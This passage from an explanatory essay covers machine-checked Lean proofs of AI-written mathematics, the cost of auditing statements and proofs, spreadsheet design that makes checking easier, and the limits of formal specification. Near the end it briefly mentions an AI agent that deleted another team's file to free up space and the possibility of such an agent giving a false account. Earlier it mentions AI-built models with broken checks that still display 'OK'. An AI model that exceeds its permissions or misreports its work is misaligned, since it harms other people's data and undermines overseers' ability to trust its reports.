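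The theorem proved in code can also be weaker than the one in the accompanying paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the paper and the Lean file together could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

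The written argument may also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is still proved. But the Lean check does not support the written proof, which is the one most mathematicians would read and build on.

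Auditing a statement usually takes far less work than auditing its proof, though the difference depends on how much of the background is already in a trusted library.

| Theorem | What people have to read | Reading time | Length of the proof | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original proof | One definition in Mathlib | Minutes | 17 million lines | 170,000 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis, shortened proof | The same definition | Minutes | 76,000 lines | 760 hours |
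| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions | 56 hours | 43.1 million lines | 431,000 hours |

(The times in hours assume 100 lines an hour, a pace for ordinary program code. Definitions of unusual groups would probably take even an expert much longer.)

Xena gives the figure of 5,600 lines and adds that nobody has yet claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Reading that many lines is an ordinary inspection, and the detection rates for program code suggest that one reader would miss many of the errors.

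Xena considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If someone had defined the largest sporadic group wrongly, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning is convincing for missing groups but less so for a definition that is too broad, since a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

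In the terms used for spreadsheet errors, a kernel rules out execution errors in the proof but not planning errors in the statement. If somebody wrote a formal specification for the wall bid that treated profit as a share of price, a computer could prove that the formula in B10 met the specification, but the bid would still be too high.

### Making a spreadsheet easier to check

Few businesses will prove theorems about their budgets, but they can arrange a spreadsheet so that people have less to read.

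The simplest way to reduce reading is to use fewer unique formulas. Skipping copied formulas cut the estimated reading time for the Enron collection by more than 95%. A spreadsheet builder can keep the number of unique formulas down by giving every rate and price its own cell, so that nobody has to type a different number into one month's formula.

Built-in cross-checks compare two ways of getting the same figure. In the wall sheet, the formula =(B10-B9)/B9 calculates profit as a share of cost from the finished bid. The result is 43%, but B6 contains 30%, so the check would expose the wrong profit formula immediately. It would not catch the problems with the lava rock price or the missing benefits. Someone also has to test that the check can fail, because a summary cell may display "OK" even when a check is broken, as in the financial models built by AI agents.

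Separate modules limit how much a reader has to keep in mind. A mathematician can use a Lean theorem after reading only its statement, because the kernel has checked its proof. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides Alpöge's proof into 14 components for this reason. Two kernels confirmed that the hypothesis follows if one hard estimate about prime numbers is assumed, so people could study that step without reading the enormous argument behind the estimate. Spreadsheets don't guarantee this separation, since any formula can refer to any cell, but a builder can give each worksheet a single block of inputs and another of results, so that an inspector can test each worksheet alone.

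Auditors can read less if someone rebuilds the spreadsheet independently and they compare the two versions. Lukasik found errors in two large spreadsheet models this way. Rebuilding used to take a lot of work, but AI models can now produce a simple spreadsheet in minutes. The second builder should work from the original instructions, not the first spreadsheet, and should preferably be a different model or a person, so that the two builders are less likely to misread the instructions in the same way.

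There is little direct evidence of how many errors these habits prevent or help people find. None of the five experiments with planted errors compared a well-designed spreadsheet with a poorly designed version of the same model. The audit of 25 workbooks found large differences between offices in both design and error rates, but this may be because careful people both design better spreadsheets and make fewer errors. The evidence that these habits save reading time is much stronger than the evidence that they help people find a larger share of errors.

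### Work without an exact specification

Machine checking needs a precise statement to check against, and most requests to an AI system are not precise. Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating ordinary mathematical writing into formal language, with every ambiguity resolved correctly, is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in all cases. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that translation usually fails. People can also resolve an ambiguity by deciding what they want. But a person asking for a helpful summary or a fair hiring recommendation has no agreed statement to start from, as the mathematicians had with the Riemann hypothesis.

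Software falls in between. In the study of AI reviewers, more than half of the supposedly wrong code changes failed tests for behavior that the original request may not have required. A proof that the code met the request would not have settled those cases.

Programmers can still specify important parts of a program exactly. For example, the coding agent's program that ignored refunds breaks the simple rule that a charge followed by an equal refund should leave the balance unchanged. A computer could check a proof that a program follows this rule for every possible amount, and a person would have to read only the rule.

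Developers are trying to make such proofs practical for more software. Lean's website lists Velvet, a tool released in October 2025 for verifying programs written as sequences of commands, as most software is. It also lists SymM, a lightweight framework for high-performance software verification. Con-leche is a useful program that AI wrote together with a proof of its most important property, and de Moura's team now wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler. But one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura warns that the present way of running outside kernels will not scale to the billion-line libraries that people are proposing.

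These projects extend machine checking to more of an AI system's output, but not to its goals. To prove that a model never deceives its users, somebody would first have to define deception in terms of the model's inputs, outputs and perhaps its internal states. If that definition were slightly too narrow, the proof could be valid and the model could still deceive users in ways the definition left out.

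People can more easily specify what an AI agent is allowed to do. The agent that deleted another team's file to free up space, for example, could have been allowed to delete only its own team's files. A computer can enforce that rule on every command without anyone reading the log. This check would not detect whether the agent deleted the wrong file of its own team or gave a false account of how it freed the space.
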